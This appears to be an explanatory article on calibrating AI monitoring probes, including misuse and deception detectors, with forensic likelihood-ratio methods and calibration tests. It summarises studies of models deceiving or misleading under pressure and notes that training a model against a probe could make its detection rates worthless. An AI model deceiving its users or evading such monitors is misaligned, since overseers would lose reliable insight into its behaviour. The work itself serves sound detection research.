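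Replacing part of the input can reveal more than deleting it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied detectors meant to detect whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a company keeping personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion within 90. The researchers deleted the rule, shuffled it or replaced it with another, and accuracy stayed the same for every probe and every specialised classifier they tested. One classifier correctly cited the position of the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. A high score from such a detector is evidence that a case resembles a violation, but little evidence that it violates the rule in question. Standard benchmarks would often miss this problem, because a model that only counts words could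 solve four of the seven that the researchers examined.

Deception probes raise a similar problem at the training stage. Developers often train them on instruction pairs, in which the same factual statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance (71.0% on a larger model), compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts.

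They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The result is consistent with that, but it mainly shows how much the wording of the instructions matters. Their standard pair produced a probe that flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model playing a company spokesperson, perhaps because a lie would have suited the role better. On one set of questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie, this probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A pair written for lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. Scores from two probes labelled "deception" can therefore be evidence for quite different things, so a report should name the instruction pair.

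Other probes are trained to recognise false statements and can miss deception that involves no falsehood. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. For instance, a model asked what a hippopotamus eats could reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Across three small models, probes trained on isolated statements flagged 79 to 84% of the lies but only 47 to 57% of the misleading answers.

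For the Llama model in that experiment, the probe also flagged 22.7% of honest answers. A flag therefore had an LR of 3.7 if H1 was "the answer is false" and 2.4 if H1 was "the answer is misleading without being false". Training on short dialogues raised detection of misleading answers to between 64% and 83% and reduced false alarms on honest answers. All the answers came from fixed lists, so the experiment is better evidence of what these probes can distinguish than of how models deceive in practice.

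Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can properly test a detector for strategic deception without examples of it that researchers are reasonably confident in. Until such examples exist, it is safer to word H1 as a claim that labellers can check. They can check whether "the model gave an answer it had elsewhere shown it knew to be false", but usually not whether "the model was trying to deceive the user".

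### What researchers agreed to require

In February 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI brought about 25 researchers together in San Francisco to discuss detecting deception. They voted on 15 principles for evaluating detection methods, and *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) gives the outcome. Five of them emerged as things that any serious paper or deployment should do:

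- establish the ground truth, including how anyone knows that a model was lying
- document the assumptions on which the method depends
- test whether it works on data unlike its training data
- specify exactly what it is meant to detect
- specify the kinds of input on which it was tested

Most of these amount to defining H1 and the test population. The participants considered several other principles desirable but not essential. One was documenting known failures, which six voters wanted to require, ten rated as desirable and one rated as neither. Another was documenting what a method actually measures, which they thought very useful but generally very difficult. The tag and the swapped rules suggest that this principle should rank higher for someone who has to act on a score.

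The participants disagreed about whether researchers must state the intended balance between false positives and false negatives. Seven called it essential, five called it desirable, and two called it neither. One participant suggested requiring it for deployed methods but not for research papers. That seems right, because nobody has to act on an alarm in a research paper.

Nine of 16 voters wanted to drop the principle that researchers should document what happens when a model is trained against the detector. They mostly considered this a separate research question, too large to require of every paper on a new method. One suggested that papers only state whether they claim the method is safe to train against. A probe report could easily include that statement, and readers would need it because training a model to lower its probe scores could make an old detection rate worthless.

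### The hypothesis pair for the running example

For the invented probe, the definitions are as follows.

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| H1 | The user asks for practical help with attacking a computer system, and the transcript indicates that the owner has not agreed. |
| H2 | The conversation does not meet that description. |
| Reference population | Harmless conversations drawn at random from the product's traffic, of which about 1% are legitimate security work |
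| Alarm unit | One whole conversation, counted once however many messages it contains |

H1 describes a request that a labeller can find in the transcript. It leaves open whether the user meant to carry out the attack, or did. A conversation in which the owner's permission is unclear falls under H2, so every conversation fits either H1 or H2. Alfano and colleagues instead labelled a chunk only if every line of reasoning about it led to the same answer, and excluded the rest from the evaluation. That gives cleaner labels, but the error rates then describe only the clear cases, and reviewers will also have to handle unclear ones.

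With these definitions, an alarm has an LR of 75, and the matching prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A reviewer who already knows that the conversation is about security should use the narrower comparison with legitimate security work, where the LR is about 8 and the prior odds are about 1 to 100. The developer should supply both sets of figures, because most reviewers will know the conversation's subject before they weigh the score.

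## Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Once H1 and H2 are defined, a developer can calculate likelihood ratios (LRs) for individual scores. The developer needs conversations labelled as H1 or H2, and uses them to fit a rule that converts any score into an LR.

### Separate data for each step

The developer needs three sets of labelled cases. The training set is for choosing the probe's weights, and the calibration set is for fitting the rule that converts scores into LRs. The developer keeps the validation set out of both steps and uses it to test how the finished LRs perform on new cases.

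Calibrating on the training set would make the evidence look too strong. A linear probe has thousands of weights, and the optimiser sets them to separate the misuse examples from the harmless ones in that set. The two groups' scores therefore overlap less there than they will on other data, and likelihood ratios fitted to them are too extreme.

A random split can put near-copies of the same case in different sets. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) had each maths problem in ten languages and kept all ten versions in the same set. For a misuse probe, the developer might keep together all conversations from one account or all variants of one attack prompt.

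The calibration cases also have to resemble the cases the probe will be used on. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe collecting such data as one of the main difficulties in forensic comparison of writing, because texts such as threats are rare or hard to obtain. Probe developers usually have plenty of harmless conversations but few confirmed cases of misuse. If they fill the gap with requests written by their own staff, the numerator of the LR will be based on those requests, which may not resemble the requests of real attackers.

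### Dividing two fitted curves

The most direct method follows the definition of the LR. The developer fits one curve to the misuse scores and another to the harmless scores, then divides the height of the first by the height of the second at the score in question. If both are normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio is a straight line:

ln LR = a + b·s, where b = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ² and a = −b(μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

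Here s is the score, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean scores of misuse and harmless conversations. In the running example the means are 3 and 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so

ln LR = 3s − 4.5

| Score | LR | Probability of misuse at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2.33 | 12 | 0.12% |
| 2.8 | 49 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 90 | 0.89% |
| 4 | 1,808 | 15.3% |

The last three scores all count as "above threshold", and 2.33 is the threshold. The LR of 75 for an alarm applies to every score from 2.33 up, so it is too high for a conversation that barely crosses the threshold and far too low for one that scores 4. About five in six false alarms score below 2.94, where the LR for the exact score is less than 75. A reviewer who knows the exact score should therefore use the LR for that score. For the conversation that scored 2.8, this lowers the probability of misuse from 0.74%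 to 0.49%.

Real scores rarely follow two normal curves with the same standard deviation, but letting the standard deviations differ can produce absurd results. If the misuse scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the harmless curve would be wider and, at high enough scores, would fall more slowly than the misuse curve. The LR would peak at about 806 for a score of 4 and drop to 180 for a score of 5, so a higher score would count as weaker evidence.

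With a kernel density estimate, the developer doesn't have to choose a distribution's shape in advance. The method places a small bump over each calibration score and adds the bumps together, but the developer still has to choose their width. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, shows that narrow bumps make the LR jump about between neighbouring scores, while very wide ones pull it towards 1 everywhere. Even with a sensible width, his estimated ratios fell steeply near the top of the range, where calibration scores ran out.

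### Logistic regression and the prior correction

Logistic regression fits the straight line directly, without fitting the curves first. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling when they apply it to a classifier's scores, and Barlow and colleagues describe it as the usual method in forensic work. The fitted model passes a + b·s through the sigmoid function to get a probability p, and an optimiser chooses a and b to make the labels in the calibration set as probable as possible. The result agrees with the ratio of the two normal curves when the scores follow normal curves of equal width, and logistic regression works better when they don't. In Morrison's simulation, one group of scores was heavily skewed. Fitting normal curves of equal width gave LRs that were all close to 1, while logistic regression stayed reasonably close to the true values.

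Like a probe's own sigmoid output, p depends on the mix of cases used to fit it. When fitted on equal numbers of misuse and harmless cases, the model outputs 90/91, or 98.9%, at a score of 3, but if only 1 in 10,000 cases is misuse, the probability of misuse at that score is about 0.9%. Reporting the 98.9% as the chance of misuse is probably the most common mistake in using a probe.

To recover the LR, the developer removes the odds that the calibration set built in:

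ln LR = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(N₁ / N₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of misuse and harmless cases. When they are equal, the last term is zero. With 1,000 misuse and 9,000 harmless cases, the model would output 90.9% at a score of 3, or odds of 10 to 1. Dividing by the built-in odds of 1 to 9 again gives a likelihood ratio of 90. If the software gave the two groups equal weight during fitting, the fit already includes this correction, and subtracting the last term would apply it twice.

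### Isotonic regression

A straight line is a strong assumption, whereas isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means weaker evidence. The standard algorithm for isotonic regression is pool-adjacent-violators (PAV).

For example, seven calibration cases in ascending order of score might have the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is harmless and 1 is misuse. The fifth case is out of order because it is harmless but scores above two misuse cases. PAV pools the third, fourth and fifth cases and gives each the average of their labels, which is two thirds. The sequence becomes 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1, which never decreases. A value of 0.67 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, and the set contains four misuse cases and three harmless ones, so the prior correction gives an LR of 2 ÷ (4/3), or 1.5. Counting the cases directly gives the same LR, since the pool contains half the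 misuse cases and a third of the harmless ones.

PAV breaks down at the ends of the score range. The bottom two cases get an LR of zero and the top two get an infinite LR, each based on only two cases. A standard correction replaces these with finite, nonzero values, but the LR still jumps suddenly between long flat stretches. PAV also fits chance patterns in the calibration data, so some forensic researchers use it only to test calibration and never to produce the LRs in a case.

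### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

In the running example, ln LR averages −4.5 on harmless conversations and 4.5 on misuse, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. These numbers have to fit together. If correct log ratios follow two normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, the means must be −σ²/2 and +σ²/2. Morrison, in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, uses this pair of curves as a target and bends the scores to fit it:

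1. Convert the calibration scores to rough LRs, for instance with logistic regression, and calculate a penalty for how often and how badly they mislead.
2. Find the value of σ for which the ideal pair of curves would have the same penalty.
3. Rank all the calibration scores together, giving the two groups equal weight, and assign each score the log ratio at the same percentile of the ideal pair.

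Unlike logistic regression, which can only fit a straight line, the new method can fit a curve, and its result is smoother than PAV's. Morrison tested the methods on 1,000 simulated calibration sets drawn from 100 sources each, and on another 1,000 drawn from 50 each. PAV tended to do worst. Logistic regression and the new method did about equally well on most sets, but logistic regression occasionally did much worse.

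He considers his method better calibrated because its outputs lie closer to the ideal curves. This argument is weaker than it may seem, because the method pushes its outputs towards those curves, and nobody knows the true likelihood ratios for real data, so the outputs can't be checked against them.

### Choosing a method

The earlier simulation does allow such a comparison for most of the methods, because Morrison specified the population and could calculate the true LRs. The errors below are medians over 100 samples from that population, restated as factors.

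| Method | Main assumption | Typical error | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curves of equal width | Both groups are normal and equally spread | Factor of 1.9 | Scores that clearly fit this description |
| Normal curves of different widths | Both groups are normal | Factor of 3.6 | Hardly ever advisable |
| Kernel densities | The developer has chosen a suitable width | Factor of 1.2 | Many scores, away from the extremes |
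| Logistic regression | ln LR is a straight line | Factor of 1.3 | Most first attempts, and small samples |
| PAV | A higher score is never weaker evidence | Factor of 1.2 | Thousands of cases of each kind |
| Bi-Gaussianized calibration | As for PAV, with normal log ratios as the target | Not in this simulation | Moderate samples where a straight line fits badly |

PAV did well in the earlier simulation and badly in the later tests, probably because of the amount of data. It had 3,000 scores from matching pairs and 148,500 from non-matching pairs in the earlier simulation, compared with 100 and 4,950 or fewer in the later tests. The earlier simulation also covered only weak evidence, since the distributions Morrison specified imply true LRs between about 0.3 and 3.7. His results are therefore little help in choosing a method when the LR is in the hundreds.

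### Why very large ratios are unsafe

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless calibration cases, and none of them scores above 4. If the true share of harmless conversations above 4 were p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.3%, so the data rule out rates much above 0.3% but are compatible with any lower rate, even one in a million. Even if every case of misuse scored above 4, the data would support an LR of only about 300 (1/0.003) for a score above 4. A much larger LR would depend on extending a fitted curve to scores where the developer has no harmless cases.

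In the running example, only 16% of misuse scores exceed 4, so the supported likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.003, or about 53. The true ratio for exceeding 4 is about 5,000, which the formula gets right because the example's scores are defined to be exactly normal. A developer with real scores would need about 32,000 harmless conversations to expect even one score above 4. With fewer conversations, the developer could easily miss a small group of innocent users who regularly score that high.

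*From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much data is needed. If LRs are calibrated, the probability of an LR above k when H2 is true is at most 1/k, because every score with an LR above k is more than k times as probable under H1 as under H2, and probabilities under H1 can't add up to more than 1. An LR of 1,000 therefore needs at least 1,000 harmless scores, and an LR of 1/100 needs at least 100 misuse scores. These are minimums, and the example may need many more harmless scores, since only about 1 harmless conversation in 14,000 has an LR above 1,000.

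### Caps and shrinkage

A fitted rule can produce LRs far more extreme than its data support. For a set of glass fragments with 320 scores from the same pane and 51,040 from different panes, bi-Gaussianized calibration produced LRs of up to about 10¹⁵. The empirical lower and upper bounds method, which Vergeer and others proposed in 2016, limited the LRs for the same data to between about 1/316 and 34,000. LRs outside that range take the value of the nearer limit. The figures 316 and 34,000 are not far from the numbers of scores in the two groups, as the rule of thumb would suggest.

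Shrinkage pulls every LR towards 1. A developer can shrink LRs by penalising steep slopes in logistic regression or by choosing a smaller target σ in bi-Gaussianized calibration. Multiplying each log ratio in the example by 0.9 would reduce the LR from 90 to 57 at a score of 3, and from 1,808 to 854 at a score of 4. Morrison notes that someone has to choose the amount of shrinkage, and that too much makes the system perform worse.

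A cap is easier to explain and leaves moderate LRs unchanged. With a cap of 300, a score of 3 would keep its LR of 90, while the probability of misuse at a score of 4 would fall from 15.3% to 2.9%. All conversations scoring above 3.4 would then have the same LR, but reviewers could still use the raw scores to decide which to read first.

### The dispute over score-based ratios

Some forensic statisticians object to calculating LRs from scores at all. A score reduces many measurements to one number, and the LR of that number can differ from the LR of the measurements. The problem is worst when a score measures only how similar two items are. A pair of ordinary voices and a pair of very unusual voices might get the same score, but the unusual pair is much stronger evidence of a single speaker.

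In Morrison's simulation, scores that ignored how unusual an item was gave LRs that were typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, whether the scores measured similarity or difference. LRs calculated directly from the measurements were typically wrong by a factor of 1.1. Morrison concluded that similarity alone is not a suitable basis for a forensic LR.

Vergeer replies that there is no single true LR, because its value depends on what counts as the evidence. The LR for a score will therefore differ from the LR for the full measurements. He compares systems by how accurate they make the posterior probabilities over many cases. By that standard, calibrated score-based LRs do worse on average than LRs from the full measurements, but better than the prior odds alone. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) makes the related argument that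 the competing systems differ only in the information they use, and proves that new information, properly used, never raises the expected loss of the best decision.

Vergeer argues convincingly for using scores, and probe developers have little choice, since nobody can realistically model the joint distribution of thousands of activations. But the argument applies to averages, and a reviewer has to judge one conversation. When the alternative is narrowed to legitimate security work, ln LR is 2s − 4, so a score of 3 has an LR of 7.4 instead of 90. A developer who published only the larger figure would consistently overstate the evidence against security professionals.

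Vergeer accepts that score-based systems can be biased against some suspects in this way. He points out that systems using the full measurements have biases too, which may be harder to see, and that a known bias can be corrected. His defence also depends on the LRs being calibrated. If they aren't, even a system using the full measurements can leave its users worse off than if they had relied on the prior odds alone.

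### One number or an interval

Every method estimates its LRs from a sample, so a different sample would have given different LRs. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless calibration cases raise an alarm. The estimated false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true positive rate is 75%, the LR of an alarm could be from about 41 to 156, before allowing for uncertainty in the true positive rate.

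Morrison and Enzinger argue in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* that experts should report this kind of uncertainty. They see an LR as an estimate of a true but unknown value, and scientists normally state how precise their estimates are.

Brümmer and Swart (2014), in *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting*, argue that a court cannot use an LR with a margin of error, because Bayes' rule needs one number. They therefore build the uncertainty into that number. The usual approach estimates the means and standard deviations of the scores and then treats them as exact. Their approach averages the probability of the score over all plausible values of these parameters, separately under H1 and H2, and divides one average by the other. Averaging the LRs or their logarithms would give an incorrect answer.

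The effect is large when data are scarce. Suppose the calibration scores have exactly the means and standard deviations of the running example, and the developer starts with no strong assumptions about either (a flat prior on each mean and on the logarithm of each standard deviation).

| Calibration cases of each kind | LR at a score of 3 | LR at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 76 |
| 100 | 74 | 1,017 |
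| 1,000 | 88 | 1,697 |
| Unlimited | 90 | 1,808 |

With ten cases of each kind, a harmless score of 4 is much less surprising, because the true spread of harmless scores might be wider than the sample's. Brümmer and Swart found the same pattern with real scores from a speaker-recognition system. When they calibrated with recordings of only three speakers, their method led to clearly fewer wrong decisions than the usual one, but the gap narrowed with ten speakers.

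They are right that calculating posterior odds requires a single LR, and an interval isn't useful in an automated policy. The interval still helps the developer decide whether to collect more cases before anyone relies on the probe. But neither approach accounts for the possibility that the curves have the wrong shape. The LR of 1,697 for 1,000 cases still depends on the assumption that harmless scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the highest one observed.

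### Calibrating outputs read from activations

Two studies from 2026 tried these methods on outputs derived from activations. Both calibrated probabilities instead of LRs and measured the result by expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap for those answers is 0.2.

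In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. In their test, the other model had learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without naming it, and the oracle had to name the word. They compared several ways of measuring the oracle's confidence, including the probability it assigned to its answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 that it wrote when asked.

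They then rescaled each measure with Platt scaling, isotonic regression and two other methods. When they fitted the rescaling on a random half of the answers and tested it on the other half, almost everything looked well calibrated. For one oracle, Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling cut the error of the answer probabilities from 0.258 to 0.018. When they instead fitted on ten of the secret words and tested on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.172 to 0.128, because some words are much harder to detect than others. Rescaling raised the error of another measure, agreement among 20 sampled answers, from 0.061 to 0.094 on the unseen words.

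A low calibration error isn't enough, as the written numbers show. On Qwen3-8B they had an AUROC of 0.516, so they were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling still reduced their calibration error on the random split from 0.579 to 0.009, essentially by replacing each number with the oracle's overall success rate. A report based on those probabilities would be well calibrated, but the corresponding LRs would all be close to 1.

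Paganelli and colleagues studied probes that predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a maths problem. For the model Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on English ranked problems fairly well in nine other languages, with an average AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language. But its calibration error was four times as high as theirs, at 0.125 against 0.031. Platt scaling on data from all the languages together reduced the error only to 0.099, while training a new probe on the same number of examples, spread across the languages, reduced it to 0.043.

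Part of the error may come from base rates, since the model solved 71.6% of the problems in English but only 14.5% in Swahili. A prior correction for each language would fix that part. Neither that correction nor a single rescaling for all languages would fix any differences in how the scores themselves are distributed across languages. A developer whose users write in several languages should therefore check the score distributions in each language before applying the same table of LRs to all of them.

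## Testing whether the likelihood ratios are calibrated

A developer who has fitted a rule for converting scores into likelihood ratios (LRs) still has to test it on the validation set. Forensic statisticians have devised several tests for this but disagree about how much some of the results mean.

### The property to test

Likelihood ratios are calibrated if a reported LR of r occurs r times as often under H1 as under H2. Forensic scientists often put this as "the LR of the LR is the LR", meaning that someone who treats the reported LR as evidence and works out its LR from labelled cases should get the same number.

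Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps (2021), in *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems*, give an example of a miscalibrated system that reports an LR of 10 for 50 of 100 H1 cases and 90 of 100 H2 cases. The LR of a reported 10 is therefore 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A reader who multiplied the prior odds by 10 would raise them when the evidence should lower them.

The calculation uses no prior odds, an advantage that Hannig, Riman and colleagues point out in *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?* A developer can therefore test LRs on any mix of misuse and harmless cases, even one very different from real traffic.

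### Why expected calibration error is not enough

Machine-learning researchers test the calibration of probabilities more often than that of likelihood ratios. They use expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. To calculate it, they usually sort cases into bins by stated probability and weight each bin's gap by its number of cases.

Expected calibration error depends on the base rate in the test set. Suppose the developer of the invented probe fits logistic regression to equal numbers of misuse and harmless conversations. On a test set with the same mix, the error is zero apart from sampling noise. On traffic where 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, the fitted model's outputs average about 10% and the error is about 0.10, even though the LRs are equally correct in both cases.

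The expected calibration error can also be low when the LRs are badly overstated. Suppose the developer uses the right prior odds, but every LR is ten times too large. The stated probabilities are then at most ten times too large. Because the correct probabilities average only 0.01%, the expected calibration error is below 0.001, which looks excellent. But a reviewer would read that a conversation scoring 4 has a 64% chance of being misuse, when the correct figure is 15%. The error stays low because almost all the traffic is obviously harmless, so the few high scores barely affect the average.

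### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, gives each case a penalty that depends on how far its LR points in the wrong direction:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over H1 cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over H2 cases]

Six cases are enough to show how it works.

| True hypothesis | Reported LR | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 90 | log₂(1 + 1/90) | 0.016 |
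| H1 | 10 | log₂(1 + 1/10) | 0.138 |
| H1 | 0.5 | log₂(1 + 1/0.5) | 1.585 |
| H2 | 0.01 | log₂(1 + 0.01) | 0.014 |
| H2 | 0.1 | log₂(1 + 0.1) | 0.138 |
| H2 | 5 | log₂(1 + 5) | 2.585 |

The average penalty is 0.579 for the H1 cases and 0.912 for the H2 cases, so Cllr is about 0.75. A system that always reported an LR of 1 would get a penalty of log₂(2), or 1, for every case. A Cllr of 1 therefore means that the LRs are, on average, no more useful than reporting nothing.

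If the last LR is 500 instead of 5, its penalty rises to 8.97 and Cllr rises to about 1.81. Four of the six LRs still favor the correct hypothesis, but this one large error makes the set worse than reporting nothing. The penalty is harsh because a reviewer who multiplied the prior odds by 500 for a harmless conversation would be badly misled.

The penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the LR gives to the true hypothesis when the prior odds are even. For example, an LR of 90 gives H1 a probability of 90/91. Cllr is therefore most relevant to even prior odds, whereas a probe usually operates at prior odds of thousands to one against misuse. Forensic scientists can repeat the calculation for a range of prior odds and draw the results as an empirical cross-entropy plot. They abbreviate empirical cross-entropy to ECE, which machine-learning researchers use for expected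 calibration error.

#### Discrimination and calibration

A high Cllr can mean that the system ranks cases badly, that its LRs are the wrong size, or both. To separate the two, statisticians apply PAV, the algorithm for isotonic regression, to the validation cases, using their true labels. PAV finds the LRs that give the lowest Cllr without reversing the order of any cases. This minimum, Cllr-min, measures discrimination, and the difference between Cllr and Cllr-min, called Cllr-cal, measures calibration.

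In the original six cases, only the LRs of 0.5 and 5 are in the wrong order. PAV gives both an LR of 1, and it gives the other four cases LRs of zero or infinity, which carry no penalty because they are all correct. Cllr-min is 0.33, leaving a Cllr-cal of 0.41. Changing the 5 to 500 gives a harmless case the highest LR, so PAV pools it with the three H1 cases and gives all four an LR of 3. Cllr-min rises to 0.54 and Cllr-cal to 1.27, so most of the increase comes from calibration.

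The invented probe has a Cllr of 0.24 if its LRs are correct. If every LR is ten times too large, Cllr-min stays at 0.24 because the order of the LRs is unchanged, but Cllr rises to 0.43, which is still well below 1. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) warn in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* that a Cllr below 1 does not guarantee that a system is well calibrated.

### Reading a Tippett plot

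A Tippett plot shows every LR from the validation set, with log₁₀ LR on the horizontal axis. One curve gives the share of H1 cases with an LR at or below each value, and rises to the right. The other gives the share of H2 cases with an LR at or above each value, and rises to the left. At an LR of 1, the height of each curve is the share of cases under that hypothesis with misleading evidence.

For the invented probe, the curves cross at an LR of 1, where both are at 6.7%. If every LR is ten times too large, both curves move one unit to the right and cross at an LR of 10. Then 23% of harmless conversations have an LR above 1, but only 1.2% of misuse conversations have one below 1. Skewed scores can also move the crossing point, so a small shift does not prove that the LRs are miscalibrated.

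Miscalibration is harder to spot when every LR is too extreme or every LR is too close to 1. LRs that are too extreme make the curves shallower, but so does a probe that separates the two groups well. Squaring every LR in the example would not move the point where the curves cross, which is at an LR of 1 and a height of 6.7%.

The plot can also be used to check that at most 1 in k harmless cases has an LR of k or more. If 5% of harmless cases had an LR above 100, the LRs would clearly be overstated. But the check is easy to pass. In the example, if every LR were ten times too large, 1.2% of harmless conversations would have an LR of 100 or more, barely above the 1% limit.

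### Four ways to measure calibration

Vergeer and colleagues compared four measures on simulated data in which they knew whether the LRs were correct. In some sets they made the LRs too large, too small, too extreme or too weak. In others they added a single very misleading LR to a calibrated set. A good measure had to separate calibrated from uncalibrated sets and give similar values for all the calibrated ones.

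Two of the older measures often failed. The first checks whether the average LR over H2 cases is 1, as it should be. As Hannig and Iyer (2021) explain in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, this average can change dramatically from sample to sample, depending on whether the sample includes a few very large LRs. In the running example, the LRs of harmless conversations have a standard deviation of 90, so even with 1,000 of them the average has a standard error of almost 3.

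The second metric counts misleading LRs stronger than 2. *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems* (Klomp, 2024) applies the 1-in-k limit, which allows up to half of H2 cases to have an LR of 2 or more. If every LR in the example were ten times too large, only 17% of harmless conversations would have an LR of 2 or more, so the count would not reveal the error.

Cllr-cal did better than either of these. The fourth measure, devPAV, was new, and did as well as Cllr-cal or better in almost all conditions. To calculate it, a developer:

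1. applies PAV to the validation LRs
2. plots the recalibrated LRs against the reported ones, with both on a log₁₀ scale
3. measures the area between that line and the diagonal, where the two values are equal, from the smallest LR of any H1 case to the largest LR of any H2 case
4. divides the area by the length of that range

The devPAV is an average error in powers of ten. For the original six cases, the range runs from 0.5 to 5, and PAV gives an LR of 1 throughout. The devPAV is 0.29, a typical error of a factor of about 2. With the 500, it is 0.92, or a factor of about 8. The measure ignores LRs outside the range where the two groups overlap, and for a good probe these LRs may include most of its strongest evidence.

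Vergeer and colleagues simulated only normally distributed log ratios. Klomp, working with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, dropped that assumption and found more mixed results. Cllr-cal was best at distinguishing calibrated systems from uncalibrated ones, but its values varied among calibrated systems. The devPAV values were more stable across datasets and sample sizes, which makes it easier to set an acceptable value in advance. A developer comparing two calibration rules on the same cases, however, may learn more from Cllr-cal.

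### The Hannig and Iyer test

Neither measure shows where on the scale the errors are. A probe's LRs might be accurate up to 50 and far too high above that, which matters a great deal when reviewers see only the highest scores. Hannig and Iyer therefore test each range of LRs separately.

If the LRs are calibrated, an LR of 30 should be 30 times as common among H1 cases as among H2 cases. So the share of H1 cases that fall in a range of LRs should equal the share of H2 cases in that range multiplied by the average LR of those H2 cases. In the running example, 1.05% of harmless (H2) conversations have an LR between 10 and 100, and their average LR is about 27. About 28% of misuse (H1) conversations should therefore fall in that range (1.05% × 27), and the actual share is also 28%.

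The discrepancy is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the expected share. It is 0 for perfect calibration and −1 if the LRs in the range are ten times too large on average. Hannig and Iyer also calculate confidence bands, which show how far the discrepancy could be from the estimate because the sample is limited.

They applied the test to LRs that other researchers had calculated for four kinds of evidence.

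| Evidence | What the test found |
|---|---|
| Car paint | A reported LR of 12,000 was too high by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. |
| Glass fragments | LRs below 10 were too low, and those from 10 to 1,000 were too high. |
| Inks | LRs were close to calibrated. |
| Fingerprints | LRs from 1/100 to 10,000 were too high. |

The car-paint system ranked pairs of samples very well, with an AUROC of 0.982, almost the same as the invented probe's, but its larger LRs were grossly wrong. There was too little data to test LRs above 1,000 for the glass fragments or above 10,000 for the fingerprints.

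Hannig and colleagues had earlier used a version of the test on two programs that calculate LRs for mixtures of DNA from several people. One program seemed to overstate the evidence more as its LRs increased. The other may have overstated it by a factor of slightly less than 10. For the largest LRs, the researchers had to extrapolate beyond their data and could not establish whether those LRs were calibrated.

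The amount of data the test needs depends on the size of the error. Hannig and Iyer simulated a system whose LRs were too low by a factor of 2 to 3. With 100 H1 and 5,000 H2 cases, the test detected the problem in about three-quarters of the simulated datasets. With 100,000 of each, it detected the problem in all of them. When the LRs were correct, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended.

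### Morrison's objection

Morrison's *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (2021) argues against using Cllr-cal and devPAV on a properly calibrated system. Both metrics compare the reported LRs with the LRs that PAV produces for the validation cases. But PAV fits chance patterns in those cases, so the recalibrated LRs look better than they are and the reported LRs look worse.

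Morrison's simulation used two normal curves with the same separation as the invented probe's. He drew 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source scores to calibrate the system, drew as many new scores of each kind to validate it, and repeated this 10,000 times. The Cllr values were centred on the correct figure of 0.24, but the Cllr-min values tended to be well below it. Cllr-cal therefore indicated a calibration problem even though the fitted model was right for the data.

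He also simulated perfectly calibrated systems that differed only in how well they separated the two groups. The median Cllr-cal varied 27-fold between them and the median devPAV varied 5-fold, although he concedes that one of the systems was rather extreme. An example in the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance* shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Its LRs are well calibrated, but their Cllr-cal is 0.022 and their devPAV is 0.116, which is equivalent to a typical error of about 30%.

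Morrison concludes that a court should ask whether the expert used a suitable calibration model and suitable data, and that it doesn't need a measure of calibration. In one case he describes, the disputed recordings were of people with West Yorkshire accents in a noisy car, but the calibration data were clean recordings of people with southern English accents. If the validation data had come from the same unsuitable source, every test could have given a good result.

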